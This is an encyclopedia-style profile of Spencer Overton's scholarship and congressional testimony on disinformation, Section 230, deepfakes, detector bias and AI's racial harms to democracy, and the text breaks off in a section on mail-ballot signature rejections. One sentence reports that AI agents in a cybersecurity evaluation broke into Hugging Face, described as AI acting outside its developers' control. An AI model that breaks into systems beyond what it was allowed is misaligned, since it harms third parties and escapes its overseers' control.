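# Spencer Overton on artificial intelligence, deepfakes, race and democracy

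## From voting rights to online disinformation, 2006 to early 2023

Spencer Overton is an American legal scholar who writes about voting rights, race and democracy. He is the Patricia Roberts Harris Research Professor of Law at George Washington University. Since 2020 he has argued that online platforms, and more recently artificial intelligence, can weaken the political power of people of color, and that lawmakers should account for that danger when they write technology law. He first made this argument in writing about Russian social media accounts in the 2016 presidential election and Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

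### Career

Overton came to technology from election law. He served on a national election reform commission led by former President Jimmy Carter and former Secretary of State James Baker, and then published *Stealing Democracy: The New Politics of Voter Suppression* in 2006. According to his biography in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's seminar announcement *Anticipating Racial Harms to Democracy from AI* (2024), he chaired the committee on government reform for Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, led the transition team's review of the federal Election Assistance Commission, and then served as Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General for Legal Policy at the Justice Department.

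Overton was president of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank on Black communities founded in 1970, from 2014 to 2023. While president, he testified to Congress on online disinformation in June 2020, October 2020 and March 2023. He testified a fourth time in November 2023, about deepfakes (recordings of people made or altered with AI). He is also the founder and faculty director of the university's Multiracial Democracy Project. On the project's GW Law School page, he defines a multiracial democracy as one that has people of many races and ethnicities and protects everyone's political freedoms, whatever their group. He judges platforms, and later AI systems, by that standard.

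### The voting law behind the argument

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 is the main federal statute against racial discrimination in voting. The Fifteenth Amendment had forbidden such discrimination since 1870, but Southern politicians evaded it with poll taxes and literacy tests that never mentioned race. When a court struck down one device, officials replaced it with another. Overton (2020), in *Testimony of Spencer Overton*, gave the example of Dallas County, Alabama, where federal courts in 1961 ordered registrars to stop making applicants interpret the federal constitution. The registrars then made applicants interpret the state constitution instead. To prevent such substitutions, the Act required "preclearance", meaning that places with a history of discrimination needed federal approval before they changed a voting rule. The Supreme Court disabled preclearance in 2013.

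Lawyers use "voter suppression" for measures that keep eligible people from casting a ballot, whether by law, intimidation or deception. "Vote dilution" leaves people free to vote but makes their votes count for less, as when a legislature splits a Black neighborhood among several districts with white majorities. Under the theory of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. Overton draws on this history in his writing on technology. He treats deceptive online ads as the latest form of voter suppression, and he rejects a platform's claim to neutrality when the results are unequal by race.

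### What the Russian campaign did

His recurring example is the Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-linked company whose staff posed as Americans online. One of its Facebook pages, Williams & Kalvin, supposedly belonged to two Black men from Atlanta. From at least January 2016 the page posted about Black achievement and dignity, then increasingly about police violence and incarceration, and gained a large following. On Election Day it ran an ad calling both candidates racists and telling readers to "boycott the election". The buyers aimed the ad at users whom Facebook listed as interested in Martin Luther King Jr., the civil rights movement, and African American history or Malcolm X.

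Overton took the wider figures from two analyses of data the platforms gave Congress. African Americans made up 12.7% of the US population at the time.

| Facebook activity aimed at Black audiences | Amount | Share of the Agency's total |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 30 of 81 | 37% |
| Followers of those pages | 1,187,810 | 36% |
| Ads | 1,087 | 38% |
| Times users saw the ads (impressions) | 15,815,597 | 47% |
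| Clicks | 1,563,584 | 50% |

The ads cost 1,350,489 rubles (about $20,257), or roughly $19 each. Of the Agency's US-focused YouTube content, 96% was about Black Lives Matter and police brutality. Its most active Instagram account, @blackstagram__, had 303,663 followers.

This evidence of racial targeting is hard to dispute. Conservatives were the other large target, and the 25 pages aimed at them had more followers (1,446,588), but the messages differed. The conservative pages warned of voter fraud and urged people to vote, while the Black-oriented pages ignored the election, promoted a third-party candidate or told readers to stay home. In *Black Trolls Matter* (2020), Freelon and colleagues separated accounts that presented as Black from other liberal ones and found that posing as a Black activist was by far the best predictor of engagement with the disinformation. Engagement measures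 whether people reacted to a post, not whether they believed it or voted.

It is less certain whether the campaign reduced turnout. Black turnout fell from 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6% in 2016, the steepest decline on record, and Overton regularly cites that fall alongside the Russian figures. But Obama was no longer on the ballot, and 2016 was the first presidential election since the end of preclearance. The ad data also run from 2015 to 2017, so some of the impressions may postdate the vote, and one person could account for several impressions. Overton acknowledged at the June 2020 hearing that "we don't know how many black voters stayed home" because of the campaign, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, *A Country in Crisis* (2024). In October he was less careful, saying that the tactics "suppressed Black votes", though he added that political scientists find the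 effect hard to quantify.

In a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues looked for an effect by matching the survey answers of American Twitter users to the Russian posts in their feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting behavior. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. This result counts against large claims about the influence of the Russian campaign as a whole, but it does not settle Overton's narrower claim, because the pages and ads in his example ran mostly on Facebook and Instagram and the study was not designed around Black voters.

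Overton's domestic example also shows targeting without establishing its effect. In September 2020, Britain's Channel 4 News reported on a voter file used by the 2016 Trump campaign. One of its eight categories, "Deterrence", contained Clinton supporters whom the campaign might discourage from voting, including 3.5 million African Americans. African Americans made up 15% of Michigan's population but 33% of the category there. In Wisconsin, they made up 5.4% of the population and 17% of the category. There is no public record of which ads those voters received. The journalists suggested a link to falling turnout, citing places such as one Milwaukee ward where it dropped from 75% to 56%. Overton gave 636 of 1,140 voters in that ward as 44%, but it is 56%.

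### Why platforms should answer for it

Section 230 gives platforms two main protections. Courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of what somebody else posts, and a platform is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers "objectionable," even if the Constitution protects that material. Congress made exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and sex trafficking, but not for civil rights law.

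Overton (2020), in *State Power to Regulate Social Media Companies to Prevent Voter Suppression*, argued that platforms could already be held liable under existing law. The Russian operatives wrote the boycott ad, and the platform would ordinarily be immune for carrying their words. But the platform also collected the data that revealed users' interests, sorted users into categories, sold access to those categories, and ran the algorithm that determined who saw the ad. Overton argued that a company that directs suppressive ads at a protected class of voters in this way contributes materially to the discrimination, so it is responsible for its own conduct and the immunity does not apply. Because federal policymakers had failed to act after 2016, he urged the states to hold such companies liable under their own laws.

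Ad delivery is a separate step from targeting and can discriminate even when targeting does not. Even if an advertiser selects no racial category, the algorithm may learn to show a job ad mostly to white users. In his October testimony, Overton cited research on a Facebook tool that built audiences for advertisers without using race. Those audiences were nearly as racially skewed as the ones from the standard tool.

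Courts developed the idea of "material contribution". In 2008 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to Roommates.com, which had required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and then filtered housing listings by the answers. The same year the Seventh Circuit held Craigslist immune for discriminatory housing ads that users had simply posted. Overton's theory depends on courts seeing Facebook's ad system as closer to Roommates.com than to Craigslist. In a 2017 lawsuit over housing and job ads, Facebook argued that advertisers choose the criteria and that it supplies only "neutral tools". It settled several such cases in 2019 and agreed to change its ad system, which left the legal question open.

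His theory has a second difficulty, which he has addressed less directly. It requires a platform to contribute materially to something unlawful, and Overton himself acknowledged in October 2020 that much suppressive disinformation does not clearly violate any law. A legislature could easily prohibit false polling dates, but "Don't go to vote" is a political opinion, and an American who published it under his own name would have strong First Amendment protection. The Williams & Kalvin ad was wrong because it used a false identity, had a foreign sponsor and selected its readers by race, so a state would have to write its law around those facts.

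### What he asked of Congress and the companies

In written answers after the June hearing, *Additional Questions for the Record*, Overton (2020) asked Congress to "explicitly state what is already the law", namely that Section 230 is no defense to federal and state civil rights claims when a company's ad targeting or delivery contributes materially to discrimination. He has never proposed repealing the statute. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Yvette Clarke later included a civil rights exception to Section 230 in a bill.

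He was just as firm that platforms should keep their legal protection for removing posts. In May 2020 Twitter added a fact-checking notice to President Trump's tweets about mail-in ballots, and two days later Trump signed an executive order intended to narrow that protection. The Justice Department proposed replacing "otherwise objectionable" in the law with "unlawful". Overton objected that a platform would then risk a lawsuit for deleting a post that gave the wrong day for an election.

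He also declined to fully endorse Representative Anna Eshoo's proposed ban on microtargeted political ads, which use personal data to target narrow groups. He supported the ban's goals but wanted a constitutional analysis first, and he worried about its effect on candidates with little money. He wrote that a Black candidate in a district where Black voters are 40% of the Democratic primary electorate might sensibly spend a small budget showing each Black voter an ad 20 times instead of showing it to everyone five times.

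Overton wanted the companies to define voter suppression more broadly, hold politicians to the same rules as other users, and give civil rights groups real-time data on disinformation networks. He noted that Facebook's 35,000 moderators amounted to only one for every 77,000 of its 2.7 billion users. He asked Congress for regular intelligence briefings and a law against deceptive election practices.

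In March 2023, the Republican-controlled House held a hearing on "Big Tech censorship". Seth Dillon of the satirical site The Babylon Bee complained that platform rules stifled comedy and speech; Twitter had locked the site's account over a joke about a transgender official. Overton (2023), in *Testimony of Spencer Overton*, replied that the First Amendment restrains government, and that private platforms exercise free speech when they choose what to carry. He said that Fox News does not censor the hosts it declines to hire, and that Truth Social may lawfully block liberals. He also discussed the limits of that freedom, noting that a newspaper can be sued for printing a "no minorities" housing ad, while Craigslist cannot be sued for hosting one. Similarly, a guest turned away because of race can sue Marriott, but Airbnb argues that Section 230 protects it from the same claim.

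### Objections, and the law since

Civil libertarians partly agree with Overton. The International Center for Law & Economics also argues that platforms have a constitutional right to moderate content, but adds that the First Amendment bars government from regulating misinformation online. Overton answers that he would regulate companies' discriminatory conduct and leave users' speech alone. This is convincing for housing and job ads, where civil rights law has long applied to newspapers, but less so for political ads, where the message is harder to separate from the choice of audience. Reason (2019) pointed out that campaigns tailored messages to narrow groups by direct mail and robocall long before Facebook, and that Bill Clinton's 1996 campaign ran ads on Christian radio promoting his signing of the Defense of Marriage Act.

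Overton wanted officials to be free to warn platforms about foreign schemes and threats of violence, and he thought existing law was adequate to deal with officials who coerce platforms. The digital rights group EFF defended Section 230 after the same hearing, but it called officials' requests to remove speech a serious problem, partly because the public cannot see how often officials make them.

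Others dispute the remedy. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2023) argued in *Misguided Federalism* that any regulation of content moderation should come from the federal government, not the states. Neil Fried, a former committee counsel who testified beside Overton in June 2020, wanted platforms to keep their immunity only if they took reasonable steps against illicit use of their services. This broader reform would cover fraud and child abuse material as well as discrimination, but it would also put far more of a platform's decisions before a court.

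Overton's later work is more cautious about reform. In *The Implications of Section 230 for Black Communities*, Overton and Powell (2024) argued that the internet had helped Black activists build movements and Black businesses reach customers, partly because of Section 230. They also found that the law leaves Black users little recourse when a platform wrongly demotes their posts. Overton had cited evidence of such mistakes in 2023, from a study which found that conservative, Black and transgender users all had content removed more often than others, but that the conservatives' posts had more often broken the rules. Overton and Powell therefore judged each proposed change, from civil rights exceptions to notice-and-takedown rules, by its likely effect on Black communities.

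Congress has not enacted the civil rights exception, and in 2026 the scope of Section 230 is still largely up to judges. A California appeals court came close to adopting Overton's theory in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), when it let a woman sue under state civil rights law over insurance ads that Facebook had allegedly steered away from women and older people. Federal courts have split on whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendation algorithms. The Third Circuit held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and therefore not immune. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit dismissed a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015.

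The First Amendment has become a larger obstacle to the state laws he favors. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to Texas and Florida social media laws back to the lower courts on procedural grounds, but a majority also said that legislators may not override a platform's editorial choices about its main feed. That position supports what Overton told Congress in 2023. It also gives platforms a new defense against liability for how they select audiences. Tech Policy Press' *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech* reports that lower courts have ruled against Democratic-backed state laws on online speech, including ones from New York and California.

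## The November 2023 testimony to Congress on deepfakes

On November 8, 2023, Overton told a House Oversight subcommittee that deepfakes would let anyone pose as a Black American in realistic video. He had spent three years writing about Russian operatives who did this with still photos and typed posts. By late 2023, consumer software could clone a voice from one minute of audio or put one person's face on another's body. Overton also presented evidence that deepfakes already harmed women and people of color more than others.

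### The hearing

Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired the hour-long session, and the Democratic minority invited Overton. The other witnesses were Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that verifies the origin of photos and videos; David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who had run research on manipulated media for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA; and Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organization WITNESS.

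Overton's written testimony ended with a general request for bipartisan action, but his answers to members were more specific, according to the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024). When Mace asked how to protect women and children from fake sexual images, he called the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, a Democratic bill, "a good start". He wanted criminal and civil penalties for distributors as well as creators, without a heavy burden of proving intent. He told Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, that nearly every state banned "revenge porn" (real intimate images shared without consent), but that those laws did not clearly cover synthetic images.

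Connolly's first questions were about satire. He gave the example of a cartoonist using AI to draw a politician as the emperor with no clothes, and asked whether a pornographic fake of the same politician would cross a legal line. Overton thought it would. He agreed that the law must protect parody, but said sexual fakes of women in politics are a problem even when they are labeled or count as satire. Connolly pointed out that public officials have limited redress for libel. Overton agreed, citing *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 decision that makes it hard for officials to win defamation suits. He later told another member that courts accept disclosure requirements more readily than outright restrictions.

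The witnesses disagreed most about technical remedies. Ibrahim promoted "provenance", which attaches to each file a secure record of when and how it was made. Doermann replied that malicious users would ignore labeling rules and could forge the records. He put the accuracy of detectors at "85 percent maybe" and no longer considered detection and removal a solution. Gregory wanted both provenance and detection, with safeguards for privacy, but noted that neither helps much against sexual deepfakes, which hurt their targets even when every viewer knows they are fake. His point supports Overton's preference for legal liability.

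### Sexual deepfakes and women in public life

Overton began his written testimony with women whose work had made them targets of fake sex videos. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had briefly led a federal advisory board, found at least three such videos of herself. After the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub criticized Prime Minister Narendra Modi, people shared a fake sex video of her more than 40,000 times, and she stopped writing. Overton argued that such videos do political damage because they drive women out of public debate.

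He supported this claim with research on online abuse. One study of the 2020 congressional elections found that women of color were four times as likely as white candidates, and twice as likely as men of color, to receive violent abuse. Another found that politically active women tweeted less after attacks. Both studies covered online abuse in general, so they make a silencing effect plausible but don't measure how much deepfakes contribute to it.

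Overton also reported that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, that 99% of the pornographic ones showed women, and that annual production had risen 464%, from 3,725 videos in 2022 to 21,019 in 2023. All these figures came from Home Security Heroes, which Euronews (2023) described as a website on protection from online identity fraud, a business that benefits from alarm about deepfakes. The fact-checking service FactCheckNI judged the main percentages to have support, but reported that the analysts had searched deepfake forums, dedicated deepfake sites and popular pornography sites. Such a search will find mostly pornography, so the 98% figure describes that collection better than it describes all deepfakes. A 2019 report by the security firm Deeptrace found 96% with a similar method, and DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) noted that Deeptrace, too, offered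 protection from deepfakes.

The growth figure is the weakest of the three. Sjouwerman (2023), in *Exponential Deepfake Porn is Out of Control And a Huge Security Risk*, relayed a competing count of 113,000 videos uploaded in the first nine months of 2023, up 54%. That is more than five times the number Home Security Heroes counted for the year, with far slower growth.

Academic research supports the claim about women. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) examined the largest sexual deepfake site, which held 42,986 videos in November 2023. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95.3% were women. Only 43 (2.2%) were political figures, and most of the rest were actors and musicians. Even so, a few prominent cases could deter many other women from running for office. The testimony's percentages do not cover race. On MrDeepFakes, about a third of the videos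 were categorized as "Asian", and Korean pop singers were frequent targets.

MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025, but by then the tools had spread well beyond specialist forums. In January 2026, regulators in several countries opened investigations after users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in ordinary photographs.

### Racial harassment, distrust and doubt about real recordings

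Overton's main example of racial harassment came from Putnam County, New York. In February 2023, high school students circulated a deepfake in which a middle school principal seemed to call Black students monkeys, say they should go back to Africa, and threaten to bring a machine gun to school. One mother said that her 10-year-old, who had loved school, began texting her for a ride home. The district disciplined the students, but the sheriff's office found no crime. Government officials have since used the technology similarly. The American Prospect (2026) reported that in January 2026 a White House account posted a photograph of a Black protester in Minnesota, altered to darken her skin and show her in tears.

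He also argued that fakes can deepen distrust between racial groups. Just before Chicago's mayoral election in February 2023, an anonymous account posted a clip in which Paul Vallas, a white candidate who had campaigned on crime, seemed to say that in his day nobody minded if a police officer killed 17 or 18 civilians. Overton told the subcommittee that the clip went viral and "that candidate lost". The sequence of events does not support the implication that the clip led to his defeat, since Vallas finished first in the February vote and lost a runoff five weeks later.

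Deepfakes can also discredit genuine recordings, because once people know that video can be faked, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a real one. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this effect the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Overton applied the idea to police violence. Bystanders' videos of killings such as George Floyd's had led to convictions, and he feared that officials would start to call such footage fake. He quoted the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, who warned that the person filming might then have to prove that the video was real. Overton described this as a future risk and cited no case involving police footage. But Ibrahim had seen governments dismiss real images from war zones when he was a diplomat at the United Nations.

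Provenance records could reduce the liar's dividend. But Overton noted in a footnote that if only expensive phones can authenticate video, people may distrust footage from the cheaper phones that many people of color use. Ibrahim told the subcommittee that the chipmaker Qualcomm was building the technology into a smartphone chip. That would solve the problem only if the technology reached cheaper phones too.

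His last group of examples concerned impersonation and voter suppression. Besides the Internet Research Agency's 2016 ads, he cited a Russian-backed network, run from Ghana and Nigeria, that posed as Americans in 2020. He also cited domestic robocalls that year which told Black voters that police and debt collectors would use the personal details of anyone who voted by mail. None of these campaigns relied on deepfakes, but Overton predicted that realistic video would make future ones more persuasive, and that platforms would struggle most with fakes in languages other than English. He noted that Facebook had failed to put warning labels on 70% of misinformation in Spanish, compared with 29% in English.

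### Why detectors work less well for some faces

A deepfake detector learns from real and fake faces to estimate whether a new face is fake. It can miss a fake or flag a real recording as fake, and the second error would add to the liar's dividend.

Overton relied mainly on *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (Trinh and Liu, 2021), which tested three detectors on sets of faces balanced by race and gender. Trinh and Liu trained some versions only on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of videos, and others with an additional set of "blended images", each combining two people's faces. The table gives the error rates for three of the five versions.

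| Error rate (%) | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Asian men | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 29.0 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 27.3 |
| Xception with blended images | 9.2 | 9.1 | 13.0 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 11.6 |
| Face X-Ray with blended images | 9.5 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

In his testimony, Overton cited a difference in error rates of up to 10.7 points as evidence that detectors fail people of color. That gap comes from the plain Xception detector, which did worst on white women and best on Black women. The versions trained with blended images all did worst on Black faces, as Overton described, but by smaller margins. He included this qualification only in a footnote. His evidence was stronger on real images wrongly flagged as fake. Xception with blended images flagged 22.4% of real photos of Asian women, compared with 6.8% for white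 men.

Trinh and Liu attributed the disparity to the training data. White people appeared in 61.7% of the real videos in FaceForensics++, and Black or Indian people in fewer than 5%, so a detector trained on few examples of their real faces. The fakes were also skewed, with Asian women's faces placed on white women's heads 61% of the time and on other Asian women's heads only 7% of the time. A detector trained on Asian features mostly in mismatched composites can learn to treat the features themselves as a sign of fakery. Trinh and Liu could not isolate the cause, and the plain Xception result complicates their explanation, because white women were the largest group in its training videos and still had the highest error rate.

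More recent tests show that the problem persists but varies by detector. In *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), detectors correctly classified 81.6% of African American faces and 87.6% of white faces. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026), Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues compared error rates across skin tones for ten existing detectors and found maximum gaps of 6.5 to 19.9 percentage points. Their method, which trains a detector to rely on cues that work equally well in every group, cut the gap to 0.73 points.

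*BabelFake* (2026) found smaller differences. It scored detectors on a scale where 100 means perfect separation of real from fake and 50 means guessing. Most demographic gaps were below 4 points, and the largest was 6.4 points in favor of white subjects. Detectors trained on one dataset had gaps below 1.6 points, while the same detectors trained on another favored white and female subjects. Better training data can therefore remove much of the bias, but it will not by itself make detectors reliable, since the best detector in that comparison scored only 79.8 overall.

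### Political deepfakes in the 2024 and 2026 elections

In January 2024, a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in robocalls that urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Overton had feared something similar, although the calls did not target voters by race. The widespread deception that many people predicted for 2024 did not happen. Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that year. They found no deceptive intent in half of them and concluded that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

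Experiments also suggest that deepfakes are no more persuasive to voters than other fake media. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment in which fake videos convinced more than 40% of a representative sample that an invented scandal had happened, but fake text and audio worked just as well. Utah Valley University's *UVU Study Reveals Concerning Information Regarding AI-Generated Content Prior to Utah Elections* describes another in which deepfakes shaped opinion as effectively as authentic video, and participants could not reliably tell them apart. The two findings are compatible because a deepfake can be as persuasive as real video without being more persuasive than fake text or audio.

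Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Some of the ads used race as a dividing issue. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, appearing to say that "radicalised white men" were the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Talarico never filmed it, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), and the words came from his old social media posts. A year earlier, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York had posted and quickly deleted a deepfake that used racist stereotypes against Zohran Mamdani, according to Route Fifty's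 *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).

Mamdani and Talarico both won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that the midterm ads did not sway voters and that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use them. Neither Talarico's victory nor Vallas's defeat can prove whether the fakes had an effect, but the evidence so far points to small effects on persuasion. Overton's concern about turnout is harder to test, because a message that kept a small share of Black voters at home could matter in a close race but barely show up in a study of opinions.

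### Laws and court challenges since the hearing

Congress acted first on sexual deepfakes, with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law meets several of the conditions Overton set out at the hearing. It covers distributors, and for images of adults prosecutors can prove either intent to harm or actual harm. Its exception for matters of public concern leaves some room for the kind of satire Connolly described. But the law punishes publication and threats to publish, not the creation of an image alone, and it gives victims no right to sue. The Senate passed a separate bill in 2024 to create that right, but the House did not vote on it before the session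 ended. EFF and other civil liberties groups warned that the 48-hour deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material without checking complaints.

The federal government has mostly left election deepfakes to the states. In October 2026 it still had no regulation of AI in political ads, as Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. In 2019, California banned deceptive deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election, according to Tech Brew (2019), and more than two dozen states now have laws on the subject.

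Several of these laws have failed in court. California expanded its rules in 2024, and they were challenged by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad that cloned Kamala Harris's voice to make her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". The video is political satire, but it also mocks a Black woman's qualifications using words she never said, which is the kind of harm Overton describes. In 2025 a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election content for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230.

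A ruling in Montana is a greater difficulty for Overton, who had told Congress that disclosure rules were the safer option. Montana required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters held that the law probably violated the First Amendment. Her order protects only the former legislator and the political committee who sued (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026). A disclaimer rule for all AI-made political ads might do better, since Montana singled out negative ones, but it might not inform many voters. The fake Talarico video already carried the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in the bottom corner of the screen.

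## How AI could harm or help a multiracial democracy: the articles of 2025 and 2026

In *Overcoming Racial Harms to Democracy from Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Iowa Law Review in January 2025, Overton (2025) called deepfakes "just the tip of the iceberg." He wanted lawmakers to also examine systems that attract little attention, such as the software that checks signatures on mail-in ballots. He sorted the dangers into four groups: manipulative information, the design of AI models, surveillance of protesters, and the running of elections. Some of these harms require intent, while others can result from skewed data even when everyone involved means well.

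Overton adopted a broad definition of AI from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. It covers nearly any machine-based system that infers predictions or decisions from the data it receives, including decades-old methods of matching voter records. He limited the article to existing technology and its foreseeable uses, and set aside future AI that might escape human control because its implications for multiracial democracy were "speculative at best." According to an investigation by the evaluator METR, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. AI acting outside its developers' control is therefore no longer hypothetical. But the attack did not involve elections or race, and how a loss of control would affect voters of color in particular is still speculative.

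### Is voting becoming more polarized by race?

Overton argues that if race predicts how people vote, politicians who are losing ground as the population changes can gain by keeping some voters of color at home or by stoking white voters' fears, and that AI makes both cheaper. He cited figures from 2016, when Donald Trump won 58% of white voters and 8% of Black voters. That gap of 50 points compares with 11 points between men and women and four between high and low earners. He also cited the political scientist Ashley Jardina, who found that 30 to 40% of white Americans identify strongly as white, and that white Americans with more racial solidarity are more willing to support leaders who sidestep democratic norms.

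Overton wrote that racial polarization was increasing, but his voting figures stop in 2016. The Pew Research Center has since compared the 2020 and 2024 elections using surveys of people whose turnout it checked against official records.

| Share of voters choosing Trump | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 55% |
| Black | 8% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 48% |
| Asian | 30% | 40% |

Race divided presidential voters less in 2024 than in 2020. The gap between white and Hispanic voters shrank from 19 points to 7, and the gap between white and Black voters shrank from 47 to 40. The change may not last, since Latino voters swung back toward the Democrats in the 2025 governors' races in New Jersey and Virginia. Still, it weakens part of Overton's case, because suppressing a group's votes helps a party only if the group mostly supports the other side. The incentive to suppress Black votes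 remains strong, but the incentive to suppress Latino votes is now much less clear.

### Impersonation, tailored ads and chatbots

Before generative AI, racial impersonation took a lot of work. From 2016 to about 2019, non-Black extremists joined an online debate about "Blaxit," the idea that Black Americans should leave the country. They posed as Black people on fake accounts, designed a logo and copied the colors of Black Lives Matter to make Blaxit look like a growing movement. Overton expects AI to remove most of this work. A propagandist who speaks no Spanish can now produce fluent Spanish posts and video without hiring anyone who might expose the scheme.

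Overton imagined a disinformation campaign two days before a close election. It starts with fake audio of a Democratic president and the leaders of the Black and Hispanic caucuses agreeing to cut funding for minority-serving colleges. Thousands of differently worded posts, along with fake research papers and local news reports, then appear to confirm it. The campaign as a whole is a prediction, though each part is technically feasible.

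AI also makes it cheap to tailor messages. An advertiser who once addressed 150,000 Latinos in Austin as one audience could write separately for unaffiliated Latina mothers in their twenties who follow a particular soccer team. Overton acknowledged evidence that this might achieve little. Ben Tappin and colleagues had found that matching political messages to more than one personal trait did not make them significantly more persuasive.

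He was more worried about chatbots, which can keep answering a person's objections one by one. Thomas Costello and colleagues had shown that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the effect lasted two months. Their chatbot used accurate information, but Overton inferred that one trained to use falsehoods could spread racial distrust or talk people out of voting.

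Later experiments support his concern about chatbots. In *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video ads tested in earlier elections. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In *Science* the same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported tests of 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that training and prompting a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than giving it personal details about the listener did, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

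The evidence on tailoring is less settled. In a smaller experiment with 900 people, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when given a person's age, ethnicity and other details, but had no clear advantage without them. All of these experiments measured opinions among people who had agreed to take part. They did not test whether a chatbot can keep Black or Latino people from voting, which is the harm Overton cares most about.

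His last concern about information was that AI would inflame white voters' cultural anxiety. Opponents darkened Barack Obama's skin in video ads in 2008, and anyone can now do the same in bulk with AI. Most white supremacists do not belong to an organized group, so tools that require no money or staff suit them well.

### Bias in the models themselves

A language model learns which words usually follow others in its training text, so it tends to reproduce the most common view. Overton called the result "homogenization," meaning that minority perspectives fade even when nobody chooses to exclude them. He gave the example of news coverage that neglects peaceful Black Lives Matter protests and dwells on clashes with police. A model trained on that coverage will exaggerate the violence. Journalists who rely on the model may then repeat the slant, and their articles become training data for later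 models.

This loop is plausible, but Overton cited no measurement of it. The dominant perspective in a model is also not always that of a white majority. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were closest to the opinions of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans, and Overton noted that some models may also underrepresent older, less diverse groups. Homogenization may therefore be as much about class, age and politics as about race.

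His evidence on language is more concrete. People of color make up over 86% of US residents with limited English, and most training text is in English. In January 2024, California's election chatbot could not answer some questions in Spanish that it answered in English, although the Voting Rights Act requires the state to provide election information in Spanish. Overton argued that such failures also dilute the votes of people they don't directly affect. If a voice assistant at the polls works badly for Latino voters, the candidates Latinos prefer lose votes, which hurts the Latinos who managed to vote. The argument depends on racially polarized voting, so it is weaker where Latinos split their votes evenly.

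Biased moderation is the best documented of these harms. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that automated systems were more than twice as likely to label tweets in Black vernacular offensive. In internal research, Facebook found that Instagram's system was about 50% more likely to disable the accounts of users whose activity suggested they were Black than the accounts of users who appeared white.

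### Surveillance that deters protest

In June 2020, weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, the data company Mobilewalla published an analysis of 16,902 phones at protests in four cities. The company used AI to predict the owners' race, age and other traits from the phones' locations and browsing histories. Police departments also used AI tools to follow protesters' social media posts. Overton argued that people who expect such monitoring will censor themselves, and that noncitizens and heavily policed communities have the most to fear.

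There is little doubt that the surveillance occurred, but its effect on protest is harder to establish. Elizabeth Stoycheff and colleagues told people about government monitoring and found that this discouraged Muslims in America from online political activity much more than it discouraged the general public. That is evidence that monitoring deters some groups more than others online, but the 2020 protests drew enormous crowds despite being monitored.

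### How an unequal error rate becomes a rejected ballot

In the 2020 election, 43% of voters cast mail-in or absentee ballots. Officials rejected 560,826 of these ballots, 32.8% of them (about 184,000) for mismatched signatures.

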